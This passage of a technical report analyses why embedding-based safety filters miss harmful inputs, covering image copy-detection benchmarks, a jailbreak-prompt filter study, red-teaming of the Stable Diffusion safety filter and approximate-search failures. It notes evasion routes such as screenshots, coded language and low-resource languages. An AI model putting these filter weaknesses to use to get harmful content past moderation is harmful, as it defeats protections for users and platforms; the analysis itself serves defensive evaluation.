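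The same term made a related network worse at classifying images by subject. Pizzi and colleagues explain that an ideal copy detector keeps even images of the same class far apart, while classification requires them to be close together. An encoder chosen for detecting copies is therefore probably poor at recognising new examples of the same harm.

#### The 2021 challenge

The test data came from the Image Similarity Challenge, which Meta, then called Facebook, ran in 2021. Contestants had to find edited copies of images from a reference set of one million. The final round had 50,000 test images, of which 10,000 were copies. In one track, contestants submitted an embedding of 256 numbers for each image, and the organisers compared the embeddings by distance. The other track allowed any method, including comparing pairs of images in detail. DrivenData's *Facebook AI Image Similarity Challenge*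 gives the winning scores as 0.6354 for the embedding track and 0.8329 for the open track.

Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues (2022), in *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*, found that entries struggled most with images that had been severely cropped or inserted into an unrelated image. Each additional edit reduced accuracy by more than the one before. The best entry in the open track found the original about half the time even when a crop left only 6% to 12% of its surface.

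*Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (Lu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports recall as well as average precision. The winning embeddings found 55.4% of the copies at the threshold where 90% of matches were correct. That precision depends on the test's high share of copies, which was one image in five. There were about 5,540 correct matches and some 620 false ones, or 1.2 false matches for every 100 images. In the running example of 10 million inputs with 100 harmful ones, the same error rate would produce about 123,000 false matches and 55 correct ones. An operator would need a much stricter threshold, which would lower recall. However, the challenge used harder edits than platforms usually see, so recall on everyday copies should be higher.

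#### Copy detection in 2026

Progress on this test has been slow. Lu and colleagues trained an encoder to track which pixels of a copy came from which part of the original. On the final-round images, it found 61.0% of copies at 90% precision, 5.6 points more than the 2021 winner. Their version that compares images in pairs reached 80.0%, against 79.2% for the 2021 runner-up. On a variant of the dataset with many near-identical images that are not copies, recall fell to 36.8%. Researchers still use SSCD as a baseline, for example in *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026).

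In the best recent comparison, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (October 2026), Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni tested openly available methods on a reference set of 98,985 images, mostly product photographs. They set each threshold so that one in 10 million comparisons between unrelated images produced a false match. With a reference set of this size, that is about one false match per 100 harmless inputs.

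| Method | Altered copies detected |
|---|---|
| Winning embeddings of the 2021 challenge | 75.5% |
| SSCD | 71.2% |
| DINOv2-B, a general-purpose image encoder | 65.0% |
| PDQ, Meta's 256-bit image fingerprint | 49.5% |

Results depend heavily on how the image was edited. Nearly all methods still worked after compression, resizing and colour changes. When the researchers cropped an image to 70% of its width and height, SSCD still ranked the original first 98% of the time, while PDQ never did. When they placed the image inside a screenshot template, the best method ranked the original first only 18% of the time. A single embedding describes the whole picture, and most of a screenshot may be buttons and comments. This matters for moderation because screenshots are a common way to share images on phones.

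Near-copies in the catalogue, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones, caused most of the false matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues normally counted near-copies as one item. When they counted them as different items, every method needed a stricter threshold, and detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell to 24% or less. A second check for matching details in the two images didn't solve this, because near-copies share those details. A moderation system has the same problem whenever a harmless image differs from a banned one only in its caption.

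Larger reference sets also need stricter thresholds. Meta's reference set held hundreds of millions of images in 2021. At one false match per 10 million comparisons, each harmless input would have an average of ten false matches in a set of 100 million.

### New harmful prompts

*Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety filter on content it had not stored. The filter uses the basic rule from the first section.

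To build the reference set, they took 15,237 English prompts labelled unsafe from a public prompt-injection dataset. They removed duplicates, malformed texts and very short ones, and kept a prompt only if at least one of two safety classifiers agreed that it was unsafe. This left 13,811 entries, which stayed fixed throughout. They compared three multilingual encoders, BGE-M3, multilingual-e5-large and jina-embeddings-v3, on four benchmarks:

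- Benchmark 1 holds other prompts from the dataset that supplied the reference set.
- Benchmark 2 is a second prompt-injection dataset, with many attacks that follow familiar templates.
- Benchmark 3 is JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.
- Benchmark 4 is NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0, which covers a wide range of unsafe content and is the most varied.

The evaluation used seven versions of each benchmark: the English version, plus Russian, Chinese and Arabic translations from each of two translation systems. The ranges below cover all seven, at a false-positive rate of about 1%.

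| Benchmark | BGE-M3 | multilingual-e5-large | jina-embeddings-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1–25.6% | 4.8–24.4% | 7.0–12.4% |
| 2 | 78.5–91.9% | 74.8–95.2% | 79.3–93.8% |
| 3 | 14.0–23.0% | 5.0–15.0% | 6.0–19.0% |
| 4 | 3.3–6.4% | 1.7–6.4% | 3.8–7.3% |

The kind of content affected recall far more than the language did. With BGE-M3, translation lowered recall on Benchmark 2 by at most about 13 percentage points, while English recall was almost 89 points lower on Benchmark 4 than on Benchmark 2. Recall on Benchmark 4 was slightly higher in translation. All three encoders had low recall on Benchmark 4, which suggests that the main problem was the reference set. Stored prompt injections are little help in recognising the many other kinds of unsafe content in Aegis. Operators face the same mismatch with any kind of harm that nobody has thought to add to the reference set, so the result is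 relevant even if the test seems unfair.

The low recall on Benchmark 1 is more surprising, because its attacks come from the same source as the reference set. The harmless prompts come from that source too, and many must lie close to the stored attacks. Keeping BGE-M3's false positives near 1% in English required a threshold of 0.79 on Benchmark 1, compared with 0.68 on Benchmark 2. The next table shows how the Benchmark 1 results changed as the caps widened. Alanova and colleagues don't state the threshold for the last row, but its rates are consistent with 0.66, the value they propose for general use.

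| τ | Cap radius | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 38° | 27% | 1.3% |
| 0.725 | 44° | 78% | 28% |
| about 0.66 | 49° | 98% | 80% |

Widening the caps by less than six degrees almost tripled recall and multiplied false positives by more than 20.

The results also show that embeddings crowd together on the sphere. In 1,024 dimensions, the size of a BGE-M3 embedding, the nearest of 13,811 random directions would typically be more than 80 degrees away from a prompt. About 96% of the harmless English prompts in Benchmark 4 were within 62 degrees of a stored attack. The crowding is much worse with multilingual-e5-large, where 98% of the same prompts scored 0.80 or higher. A filter with that encoder and a threshold of 0.65, the default in WSO2's guard, would block almost everything.

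### One threshold and a larger reference set

An operator can't set a separate threshold for each benchmark, because live traffic mixes all kinds of prompts. Alanova and colleagues propose a threshold of 0.66 for every language and write that it keeps false positives low in most cases. Their figures support that claim only on Benchmark 2. The table shows English results for BGE-M3 at about that threshold, first with a random quarter of the reference set and then with all of it.

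| Benchmark | Recall, quarter | False positives, quarter | Recall, full | False positives, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 63.2% | 98.1% | 80.1% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 0.7% | 94.0% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 62.0% | 28.0% | 80.0% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 16.9% | 5.5% | 28.8% | 11.8% |

With a fixed threshold, adding an entry to the set cannot lower recall or the number of false positives, because the filter still flags everything it flagged before. In some of the translated results on Benchmark 2, recall is lower with the full set than with three quarters of it, so the threshold must have changed between those runs. Only the English results therefore allow a fair comparison.

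The value of the extra entries depends on the content. On Benchmark 2, the full set with a slightly higher threshold caught more attacks than half the set (91.9% versus 89.1%) and had a lower false-positive rate (1.0% versus 1.2%).

On Benchmark 4, the full set caught about 5% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1.0%, and 28.8% at a rate of 11.8%. Linear interpolation gives about 15% at a rate of 5.5%. The quarter set caught 16.9% at that rate, so quadrupling the set seems to have helped no more on this benchmark than lowering the threshold would have. The added entries were more prompt injections, so the experiment didn't test the effect of adding a few well-chosen examples of the kinds of harmful prompts missing from the set.

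### What threshold produced the 96% cut in attacks?

Alanova and colleagues also put the filter in front of three language models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5) and counted the harmful prompts that still got a harmful answer. On Benchmark 1, the filter cut successful attacks by 96.2% on average. This seems to contradict a recall of 20% to 26%, and it is more confusing because the abstract links the reductions to strict limits on false positives.

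The paper doesn't give the threshold for this experiment, but we can estimate from the results how much the filter blocked. The success rate after filtering covers only the prompts that got past the filter. For one set of Russian translations, five attacks on Qwen succeeded, and they made up 62.5% of the prompts that got through. Eight of the 500 harmful prompts must therefore have got through, so the filter blocked 98.4%. The same calculation gives 97% to 99% for the other translated inputs.

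The threshold was therefore far below the one for a 1% false-positive rate, at which the filter caught 22% of these Russian prompts. It was probably also below 0.66. At about that value, the filter caught 82% of the Russian prompts and already flagged 44% of the harmless ones. In English, it caught 98% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 80%. The filter did achieve the 96.2% cut, but at a threshold that blocks too many ordinary requests for any operator to deploy.

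On Benchmark 2, the filter cut successful attacks by 50.0% on average, a smaller but more useful result. The numbers of prompts that got through are consistent with thresholds of about 0.66 to 0.70, where the false positive rate was below 2%.

For one set of Russian translations, the filter blocked about 72% of the harmful prompts but reduced successful attacks on Qwen by only 53%. The attacks it missed succeeded 31.0% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the whole set. Missed attacks were more likely to succeed in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and input on this benchmark. One plausible reason is that the filter and the models both handle familiar attacks best, so the filter often blocked prompts that the model would have refused anyway. Recall counts every harmful prompt equally, so it can overstate how much protection a filter adds.

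### A category with no entries

The safety filter released with the image generator Stable Diffusion shows how a filter can miss a whole category of harmful content. Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out its design from the version 1.4 code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). The filter embeds each generated image with CLIP, an encoder that places images near the captions that describe them. It then compares that embedding with 17 fixed ones, each made from a word or phrase for an unwanted concept.

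Every concept has its own threshold, so the caps have different sizes. The filter blacks out the image if

$$\cos(f(x),c_i)>\tau_i\quad\text{for any } i=1,\ldots,17.$$

Three more vectors represent depictions of children. If an image is close to one of these, the filter lowers the thresholds for the other 17 vectors, so each of them matches a wider range of images.

The released code contained the vectors but not the words they encoded. Rando and colleagues identified the concepts and found that all 17 were about nudity or sexual content. None covered violence or gore, and the filter let violent images through. To block these images, the developers would have had to add concepts for violence. Widening the caps would have been a poor fix, since a violent image may be no closer to a sexual concept than a harmless image is.

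The gap was hard to see because the code did not include the words for the content the filter covered, so application developers who used it had no list to check. A test set containing only sexual images would not have revealed the gap, however many images it contained.

### Where encoders misplace unusual inputs

A filter can miss a harmful input even when its reference set contains a matching example, because the encoder may place the input too far from that example. Encoders learn from their training data which items are similar, so they are least reliable on whatever was rare in that data. Most of the recent evidence comes from search engines and language models, so applying it to safety filters is an inference.

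#### Coded language

To avoid moderation, people replace sensitive words with expressions that look harmless. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, labelled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky to study such expressions. They classified the expressions by how they hide their meaning, because the same methods recur as the expressions change. Language models given this classification were better at detecting new coded expressions.

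*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested language models on coded language in Chinese online reviews, including words disguised by their sound, and found that even strong models often missed it. Neither study tested an embedding filter, which probably has a harder task. A language model can follow instructions to look for a hidden meaning, whereas an encoder only converts the text into a single vector. If its training data didn't include a slang term for a drug, the encoder may well place a post containing that term near posts about the word's usual meaning.

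#### Unfamiliar names

Rare names can cause a different error, in which the encoder recognises the general type of thing but loses the detail that matters. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes this pattern in search systems built on embeddings. For a question about an obscure place, the encoder may capture that the answer is a location but fail to separate that place from others nearby in the embedding space. Accuracy is good for common names but drops quickly for rare ones, and plain keyword search does better on some types of question.

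*With Argus Eyes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and calls it a systematic problem with rare entities. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) found that leading encoders often missed people, things or events named even in texts as simple as short image captions.

A safety filter is then likely to produce both misses and false positives. Suppose the reference set contains an advert for a newly banned drug whose name the encoder doesn't recognise. The encoder may represent the advert as generic text about pills. Adverts for ordinary medicines could then score as high as a second advert for the banned drug, and no threshold would separate the two kinds. A list of exact names would catch the second advert if the seller spelled the drug's name correctly.

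#### Languages with little training data

The codebook study covers Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which all have plenty of training text, so it leaves out the languages where encoders do worst. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of search across languages, found that multilingual-e5 and gte-multilingual scored lowest on languages with little training data. It attributes this to the imbalance between English and other languages in the training data.

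*LionGuard 2* (2025), a paper on a content moderation system, reports the average similarity between the embeddings of English sentences and their translations. With BGE-M3 it was 0.797 for Malay, 0.692 for Chinese and 0.641 for Tamil. At τ = 0.66, a Tamil translation of a stored English prompt would on average fall just outside that prompt's cap, and the filter would miss it unless another entry was close enough. At the stricter threshold of 0.79 that Benchmark 1 required in English, even the average Malay translation would barely meet the threshold. With Cohere's embed-v4.0, the average for Tamil was only 0.351.

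A lower threshold for Tamil might help, because harmless Tamil prompts probably also score lower against English entries. Lower thresholds worked for the three languages in the codebook study. On Benchmark 1, the threshold that gave a false-positive rate of about 1% was 0.79 for English prompts and 0.73 to 0.75 for translated ones. The operator would need to know each prompt's language and have enough harmless examples in that language to set the threshold.

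The other option is to use a better encoder. *Benchmarking Cross-Lingual Semantic Alignment in Multilingual Embeddings* (2026) compared 13 encoders on four datasets and found that only those trained on pairs of translations, or specifically to recognise similar meanings, placed different languages close together. Neither model size nor architecture explained the difference. *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) found severe misalignment in existing encoders but reduced it considerably with extra training.

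An encoder can retain a text's meaning even when its embeddings of translations have low similarity. In *LionGuard 2*, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large aligned Malay and Tamil with English less well than BGE-M3 did, yet a classifier trained on the OpenAI embeddings gave the best moderation results. A filter that compares Tamil prompts with English entries by cosine similarity alone could not have used all the information in those embeddings.

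## Why does approximate search miss matches?

Even when an encoder places a harmful input well within the threshold of a stored example, the filter will miss it if the search never compares the two. This can happen in any approximate search because the index selects only some entries for comparison.

Researchers have measured the resulting losses on general text and image search, where they call each input a query. The measurements show how indexes behave, but none of those cited here comes from a safety filter, so applying them to harmful content requires inference.

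### Searching the nearest clusters

A partition index divides the entries into clusters, usually with k-means, which puts each entry in the cluster with the nearest centroid (the average of the cluster's entries). The software compares each input with the centroids, then with every entry in the nearest few clusters. The nprobe setting is the number of clusters it searches.

In a simple example, a filter has six entries on a two-dimensional plane and flags any input within a distance of 4 of any entry. The input is at (7, 5).

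| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | (0, 5), (3, 0), (3, 10) | (10, 5), (16, 3), (16, 7) |
| Centroid | (2, 5) | (14, 5) |
| Distance from input to centroid | 5 | 7 |
| Distance from input to nearest entry | 6.4 | 3 |

The entry at (10, 5) is a match, but the input is nearer to the centroid of cluster 1. With nprobe at 1, the software searches only cluster 1, finds nothing within a distance of 4 and lets the input through. With nprobe at 2, it finds the match but compares the input with all six entries, so it saves no work.

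The missed entry is at the edge of its cluster, far from the centroid. The only stored example of a rare kind of harm may well end up there, because there are no similar entries for it to form a cluster with. Suppose the operator stores more examples at (10, 5) and recomputes the centroids. With three entries there, the centroid of cluster 2 is 5.4 from the input, and the search still skips all three. With five, the centroid is 4.7 away, so the search picks cluster 2 and finds all five.

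In *Towards Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split 10 million image embeddings into 10,000 clusters and searched them with text queries. When they searched only one cluster per query (nprobe = 1), the search returned at least one of the ten true nearest neighbours for 75% of queries. When they searched eight, it did so for 98%. To return at least nine of the ten for 99.85% of queries instead of 84%, they had to slow the search from 3,395 queries a second to 218.

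### Walking through a graph

A graph index links each entry to a limited number of others, mostly nearby ones. The most widely used design, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), has several layers. The upper layers hold few entries, so the search can cover long distances quickly before it reaches the bottom layer, which holds every entry. DiskANN is another graph index, designed for collections too large to fit in memory.

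Both search in roughly the same way:

1. Put a starting entry on a shortlist.
2. Take the closest unexplored entry on the shortlist and measure the distance from the input to everything it links to.
3. Add these entries to the shortlist, and drop the farthest ones if it is now too long.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shortlist has no unexplored entries, then return the closest.

The maximum length of the shortlist is called efSearch, or ef. In the following example, T is the only entry close enough to the input to count as a match. Links run one way, and each entry has at most two.

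| Entry | Distance from input | Links to |
|---|---|---|
| E (start) | 9 | P, D |
| P | 5 | Q, R |
| Q | 4 | P, R |
| R | 6 | P, Q |
| D | 8 | E, T |
| T (match) | 1 | Q |

The next table shows the shortlist after each step.

| Entry explored | Shortlist, efSearch = 3 | Shortlist, efSearch = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| E | P, D, E | P, D, E |
| P | Q, P, R | Q, P, R, D |
| Q | Q, P, R | Q, P, R, D |
| R | Q, P, R (stop) | Q, P, R, D |
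| D | | T, Q, P, R |
| T | | T, Q, P, R (stop) |

With efSearch at 3, exploring P pushes D off the shortlist. Only D links to T, so the search ends at Q, at a distance of 4, and never measures the distance to T. With efSearch at 4, the search finds T.

Hua, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Detect and Fix Hardness for Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, worked out how long a shortlist guarantees success. Let $F(x)$ be the rank of entry $x$ by distance from the input, so that T has rank 1 and E has rank 6. The escape hardness from entry $u$ to entry $v$ is

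$$EH(u,v)=\min_{p}\ \max_{x\in p}F(x),$$

where $p$ runs over all paths from $u$ to $v$. Each path is only as good as its farthest entry, and the formula picks the path on which that entry ranks best. A search that starts at $u$ is certain to reach $v$ if efSearch is at least $EH(u,v)$. The only path from E to T goes through D, and its worst rank is 6, so a shortlist of 6 guarantees success, although 4 happens to be enough.

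In a large collection, the entry that blocks the search's path to a match may rank in the thousands, and a shortlist long enough to include it slows the search. On the text-to-image data, the critique's HNSW index with a shortlist of 4,096 entries (efSearch) found at least three of the ten true neighbours for 99.88% of queries, but it handled only 451 queries a second.

Default efSearch settings are far lower. *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search* (Zhang and Miller, 2025) lists defaults of 40 for the database extension pgvector and 16 for Faiss. OpenSearch sets efSearch equal to the number of neighbours requested. A filter needs only the nearest neighbour, so an operator who requests one neighbour from a system that does this may get a shortlist of one.

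### Two indexes with the same average recall

Operators usually tune nprobe or efSearch until average search recall reaches a target such as 0.9. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tuned DiskANN to an average recall of 0.9 on MSMARCO, a collection of 8.8 million text passages with about 6,900 questions from Bing. DiskANN still returned none of the ten true nearest neighbours for 4.8% of the questions.

The average hides these failures because DiskANN did very well elsewhere, returning all ten neighbours for 76.6% of the questions. To expose them, the critique proposes a measure called Robustness-δ@K. If $R_j$ is the search recall on query $j$ when the search returns $K$ neighbours, and there are $n$ queries, then

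$$\text{Robustness-}\delta@K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[R_j\ge\delta].$$

The bracketed term equals 1 if the query's recall is at least δ and 0 otherwise. With K = 10 and δ = 0.1, the measure is the share of queries for which the search finds at least one of the ten nearest neighbours.

| Measure, at an average recall of 0.9 | ScaNN | DiskANN |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness-0.1@10, MSMARCO | 0.991 | 0.952 |
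| Robustness-0.1@10, text-to-image | 0.9997 | 0.9791 |
| Robustness-0.9@10, text-to-image | 0.77 | 0.81 |

DiskANN is better at finding nearly all of an input's neighbours, and ScaNN is better at finding at least one. A filter needs only one match to flag the input, so the first two rows matter more to its operator.

The same pattern held for other indexes of the two types. Across four datasets, graph indexes were 3.4 to 7.6 times as likely as partition indexes to return none of the top ten. On the easiest dataset, though, even the graph indexes did this on only about one query in a thousand.

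Failed graph searches also tend to return entries farther from the input than failed partition searches do. In the critique, when HNSW found at most three of the ten nearest neighbours, more than 41% of the entries it returned were outside the true top 100. For equally severe failures in a partition index, the figure was under 2%. So a partition index that misses the best match may still return another entry above τ, while a graph search that stops in the wrong region probably won't.

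### How much difficulty varies

Some inputs need far more work than others. In *Steiner-Hardness*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted how many distances a graph search had to calculate to reach 90% recall on each query in a collection of image embeddings, and the number varied by three orders of magnitude. They also describe a question-answering system whose recall averaged 0.97 but was below 0.2 on some hard queries.

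Zhang and Miller found a similar spread when they requested 1,000 neighbours for each MSMARCO question. With efSearch at 2,000, average recall was 0.97, but recall was below 0.9 for about 1,000 of the 6,900 questions.

A longer shortlist doesn't always solve the problem. In *ANNiE*, a paper on estimating search effort in advance, Wang, Chatzakis and colleagues (2026) note that some queries can't reach their recall target at any efSearch, because the graph has no path to enough of their neighbours. They also cite a finding that the order in which entries are added to an HNSW index can change the computation a query needs by a factor of up to five. The same input can therefore be harder to search for in one copy of the index than in another with the same entries.

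Hua and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to how well an input's true neighbours are linked to one another. A search that reaches one of these neighbours can reach the rest if they are well linked, but it may find a few and stop if the links are sparse. The theoretical guarantees for graph indexes also hold only for inputs identical or very close to a stored entry. For a safety filter, this suggests that near-exact copies are the easiest inputs to match and that search errors occur mostly on inputs scoring just above τ.

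### Inputs unlike the stored entries

Approximate search indexes do much worse on out-of-distribution queries, whose embeddings are distributed differently from the stored ones. The standard example is searching a collection of images with text queries, because an encoder that embeds both still tends to place them in separate regions.

*RoarGraph* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared visual and text queries on two image collections and one video collection. With a partition index that searched the 50 nearest clusters, recall was above 0.97 on all three collections for visual queries, but 0.91, 0.20 and 0.52 for text queries. To reach a recall of 0.95 on one of the image collections, HNSW had to visit 14,374 entries for a text query, compared with 1,568 for an image query.

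Approximate search misses matches when an input's nearest neighbours are far from each other, because the index relies on them being close together. Chen and colleagues found that text queries were typically 2 to 11 times as far from their nearest neighbour as visual queries were, and that the text queries' neighbours were also farther apart. For example, if stored entries lie near the surface of a ball and an input lies deep inside it, the input's nearest entries may be on opposite sides of the ball, in different clusters with no short path between them.

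The problem remains in newer software. Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues (2025) tested 22 index implementations in *VIBE* and found that general-purpose indexes performed significantly worse on out-of-distribution queries. The best general-purpose indexes still beat specialised methods on text and text-to-image search. One out-of-distribution dataset contains only text, with short questions as queries and longer passages as entries.

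Not every out-of-distribution query is hard. In a collection of 10 million images, Hua and colleagues found that about 30% of these queries had well-connected neighbours, while about 10% of ordinary queries had neighbours with very few links between them.

A filter that compares photographs with photographs should usually avoid the worst of these losses. The risk is greater for a filter that compares images with text descriptions, long prompts with short banned phrases, or Tamil prompts with English entries. Filters with short lists, such as Stable Diffusion's, which has 17 concepts, can use exact search instead.

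### One match or ten

Let $m$ be the number of reference entries that score at or above τ for an input. The filter needs to find only one of them. If the search misses each entry independently with probability 0.1, it misses all of them with probability $0.1^m$. That is 10% for an input with one match and one in 10 billion for an input with ten. The same miss rate can therefore have almost no effect on detecting a common kind of harm with many stored examples, but it loses a tenth of the detections for a kind with only one.

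In practice, misses on the same query are correlated. If they were independent, an index with an average recall of 0.9 would miss all ten of the closest matches for only one query in 10 billion. DiskANN missed all ten for 4.8% of MSMARCO questions.

A slightly better model assumes that a share $c$ of searches fail completely and that the rest miss each match independently with probability $p$:

$$P(\text{all missed})=c+(1-c)\,p^m.$$

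For each index in the table, $c$ is the share of MSMARCO questions for which it found none of the top ten matches, and $p$ is set to keep average recall at 0.9. The results are only illustrative because the calculation assumes that all matches are equally easy to find.

| Matches, m | Independent misses | ScaNN (c = 0.009) | DiskANN (c = 0.048) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
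| 5 | 0.001% | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.9% | 4.8% |

The filter still misses inputs with a single match most often, but the gap is smaller than it would be if the search missed each match independently. In this model, it misses them 11 times as often as inputs with ten matches when it uses ScaNN, and about twice as often when it uses DiskANN. Adding a second example helps a lot with ScaNN. With DiskANN, it halves the miss rate, and further examples make almost no difference.

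Misses can be correlated. Similar entries usually share a cluster, so a search skips them together, as it did with the three entries at (10, 5). Similar inputs can also fail in the same way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested a question-answering system that could search again after a failed search, and about two thirds of those retries also failed. If filters behave similarly, a user who gets one version of a banned image past the index has a good chance of getting the next one past it too.

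Approximate search can miss the same entry for every input. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) describes entries that link to others but have no links leading to them. A search can't find such an entry unless it starts there. These entries are extremely rare in a newly built index but appear when new entries replace old ones. If one of them is the only example of its kind, the filter effectively has no example of that kind.

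### Does search recall exaggerate the problem?

Two papers from 2026 argue that search recall makes approximate search look worse than it is. In *Semantic Recall for Vector Search*, Kuffo, Tsakalidou and colleagues (2026) point out that many of an input's nearest neighbours are irrelevant to it. These neighbours are often almost equally far from the input, so an index can easily return one in place of another. Search recall counts this as an error, although no user would care.

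Their alternative, semantic recall, counts only relevant neighbours. If $G$ is the set of relevant entries among the true nearest neighbours and $\hat R$ is the set the search returns, semantic recall is $|\hat R\cap G|/|G|$. They tested it on 250 questions about the MSMARCO passages, using ScaNN to find 100 neighbours for each question and a language model to judge which were relevant.

| Relevant entries in the true top 100 | Search recall | Semantic recall |
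|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 0.762 | 0.903 |
| 20 to 80 | 0.903 | 0.937 |
| 80 or more | 0.976 | 0.978 |

For questions with few relevant entries, more than half of the apparent loss in search recall was harmless. But the index still missed about 10% of the relevant entries for these questions, compared with 2% for questions with 80 or more. Kuffo and colleagues suspect that questions with few relevant entries also explain the long tails of low recall in earlier studies.

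When an input has only one relevant entry, semantic recall is 1 if the search finds it and 0 if not. The average over many such inputs is the share of these matches that the search finds, which is what a filter's operator needs to know. The operator doesn't need a language model to judge relevance, because an entry is relevant if it scores at or above τ.

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, go further and propose judging results by distance alone. If $d_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th true neighbour and $\tilde d_i$ the distance to the $i$-th entry returned, the score is

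$$\frac{1}{\text{Ratio@}k}=\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tilde d_i/d_i}.$$

A search that returns different entries at the same distances scores a perfect 1. Aumüller, Bernhardsson and Faithfull (2018) had already allowed for near misses in *ANN-Benchmarks*, with a version of recall that accepts any entry only slightly farther away than the last true neighbour.

High recall can require much more computation. On average, HNSW needed 9.4 times as many distance calculations to reach a recall of 0.95 as to reach 0.95 on the new score. The extra computation often had little benefit. In tests on four collections of labelled images, Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis replaced up to 60 of the 100 true neighbours with the next-nearest entries, and the share of neighbours with the correct label stayed at 94% or more of its original value. Answers from a language model that used retrieved passages also barely changed.

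These tests favour approximate search in two ways. The image collections contain tens of thousands of images in ten classes, so the next-nearest entry usually has the same label. The tests also used the best available substitutes, whereas a failed graph search often returns entries from outside the top 100.

When only one stored entry is relevant to an input, no other entry is a good substitute for it. In the first section's example, input B has a similarity of 0.86 to the violent group's stored poster and 0.51 to the next entry, so a filter with τ = 0.85 flags B only if the search finds the poster. The corresponding distances are 0.53 and 0.99. If the search misses the poster and returns other entries, all at a distance of about 0.99, the new score is 0.54 for $k=1$, 0.92 for $k=10$ and 0.99 for $k=100$. Ordinary recall at $k=100$ would also be 0.99, so when $k$ is large, both measures are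 nearly perfect even though the filter has missed the input.

When approximate search misses a stored example of a common kind of harm, such as a firearms advert, another example can replace it, but a kind with only one stored example has no replacement. Loh and Lee (2026) make a similar distinction in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases* between tasks with interchangeable results and copy detection, where a single missed copy is an error.

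The question-answering test in *Towards Robustness* is somewhat closer to a filter's task, because a single relevant passage can be enough to answer a question. A language model answered 76.7% of the questions correctly with exact search, and 74.9% with either ScaNN at an average recall of 0.90 or DiskANN at 0.96. The loss was small overall but concentrated in the failed searches. When the search found only one of the ten neighbours, accuracy was about 40% of its level with exact search. Some questions have dozens of relevant passages, so this test probably understates the loss for an input with only one match.

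### Are tail inputs hard queries?

The evidence on hard queries comes from ordinary questions and pictures, and none of it shows that rare kinds of harmful input are hard queries in a working filter. There are still good reasons to infer that they are. A lone entry is likely to be far from its cluster's centroid, and in a graph few other entries will have it among their nearest neighbours, so few will link to it. A new example of a rare kind may also be only just within the threshold, where search is less reliable than for near-exact copies.

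There is also reason to doubt that tail inputs are hard to search for. Jääsaari and colleagues measure difficulty by relative contrast, the average distance from the input to all entries divided by the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. A low value means a hard query, because the nearest neighbours are not much closer than the average entry. A tail input that is close to its one match and far from everything else has high contrast for $k=1$, which would make it easy. However, *Steiner-Hardness* found that the links around an input predict how much work a graph search takes much better than distances do, so a lone entry with few links could still be hard to reach.

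The single-match argument doesn't depend on whether tail inputs are harder to search for than others, because a filter has fewer chances to catch them either way.

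## Can an index bound its misses on every query?

Exact search is the simplest way to prevent index misses for a kind of harm with only one stored example. It becomes too slow for very large reference sets, but some newer methods limit the chance of a miss on each input with less computation. Their developers tested them on general image and text search, not on safety filters.

### The cost of exact search

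The reference set of harmful English prompts in the codebook study has 13,811 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each, which take up about 57 MB at four bytes per number. Comparing an input with all of them takes 14 million multiplications, or roughly a millisecond on one processor core. A prompt filter of this size does not need an approximate index.

Loh and Lee timed exact search with Faiss on a 32-core server.

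| Entries | Time per input, one thread | Inputs per second, 32 threads |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 9–88 ms | 409–1,600 |
| About 10 million | 165–771 ms | 51–138 |
| 100 million | 873–1,177 ms | 8–12 |

The vectors in the largest collections had only 96 to 128 numbers each. At the same speed, searching 100 million embeddings of 1,024 numbers each would take about nine seconds per input on one thread. The embeddings would fill 410 GB of memory.

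The practical limit on exact search depends on traffic. A chatbot that takes seconds to answer can easily spare a tenth of a second to search a million entries. A platform that checks a billion images a day must process about 11,600 per second. At the speeds in the table, it would need 7 to 28 servers for a million entries and 1,000 to 1,400 for 100 million. For most operators, exact search probably stops being practical somewhere between one million and ten million entries. Better software can raise that limit, since Loh and Lee's version of exact search handled batches 1.5 to 8.4 times as fast as Faiss.

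### Indexes tuned to a high average

Larger sets need an approximate index. Loh and Lee tested how well tuning an index to a high average recall ensures high recall on individual queries. They tuned three common types to an average recall of 0.99 on collections of about one to five million vectors, then counted the new queries with recall below 0.99.

| Queries | Below 0.99, k = 10 | Below 0.99, k = 100 |
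|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.8–7.3% | 5.0–19.2% |
| Out-of-distribution | 19.9–98.4% | 51.4–99.6% |

The figures for ordinary queries overstate the problem for a filter, which needs only one match. At $k=100$, a query falls below 0.99 recall if the index misses two of its 100 nearest neighbours. The out-of-distribution failures were often much more serious. On one image collection searched with text, a partition index had an average recall of 0.37 at $k=10$, and 60% of queries were below 0.5.

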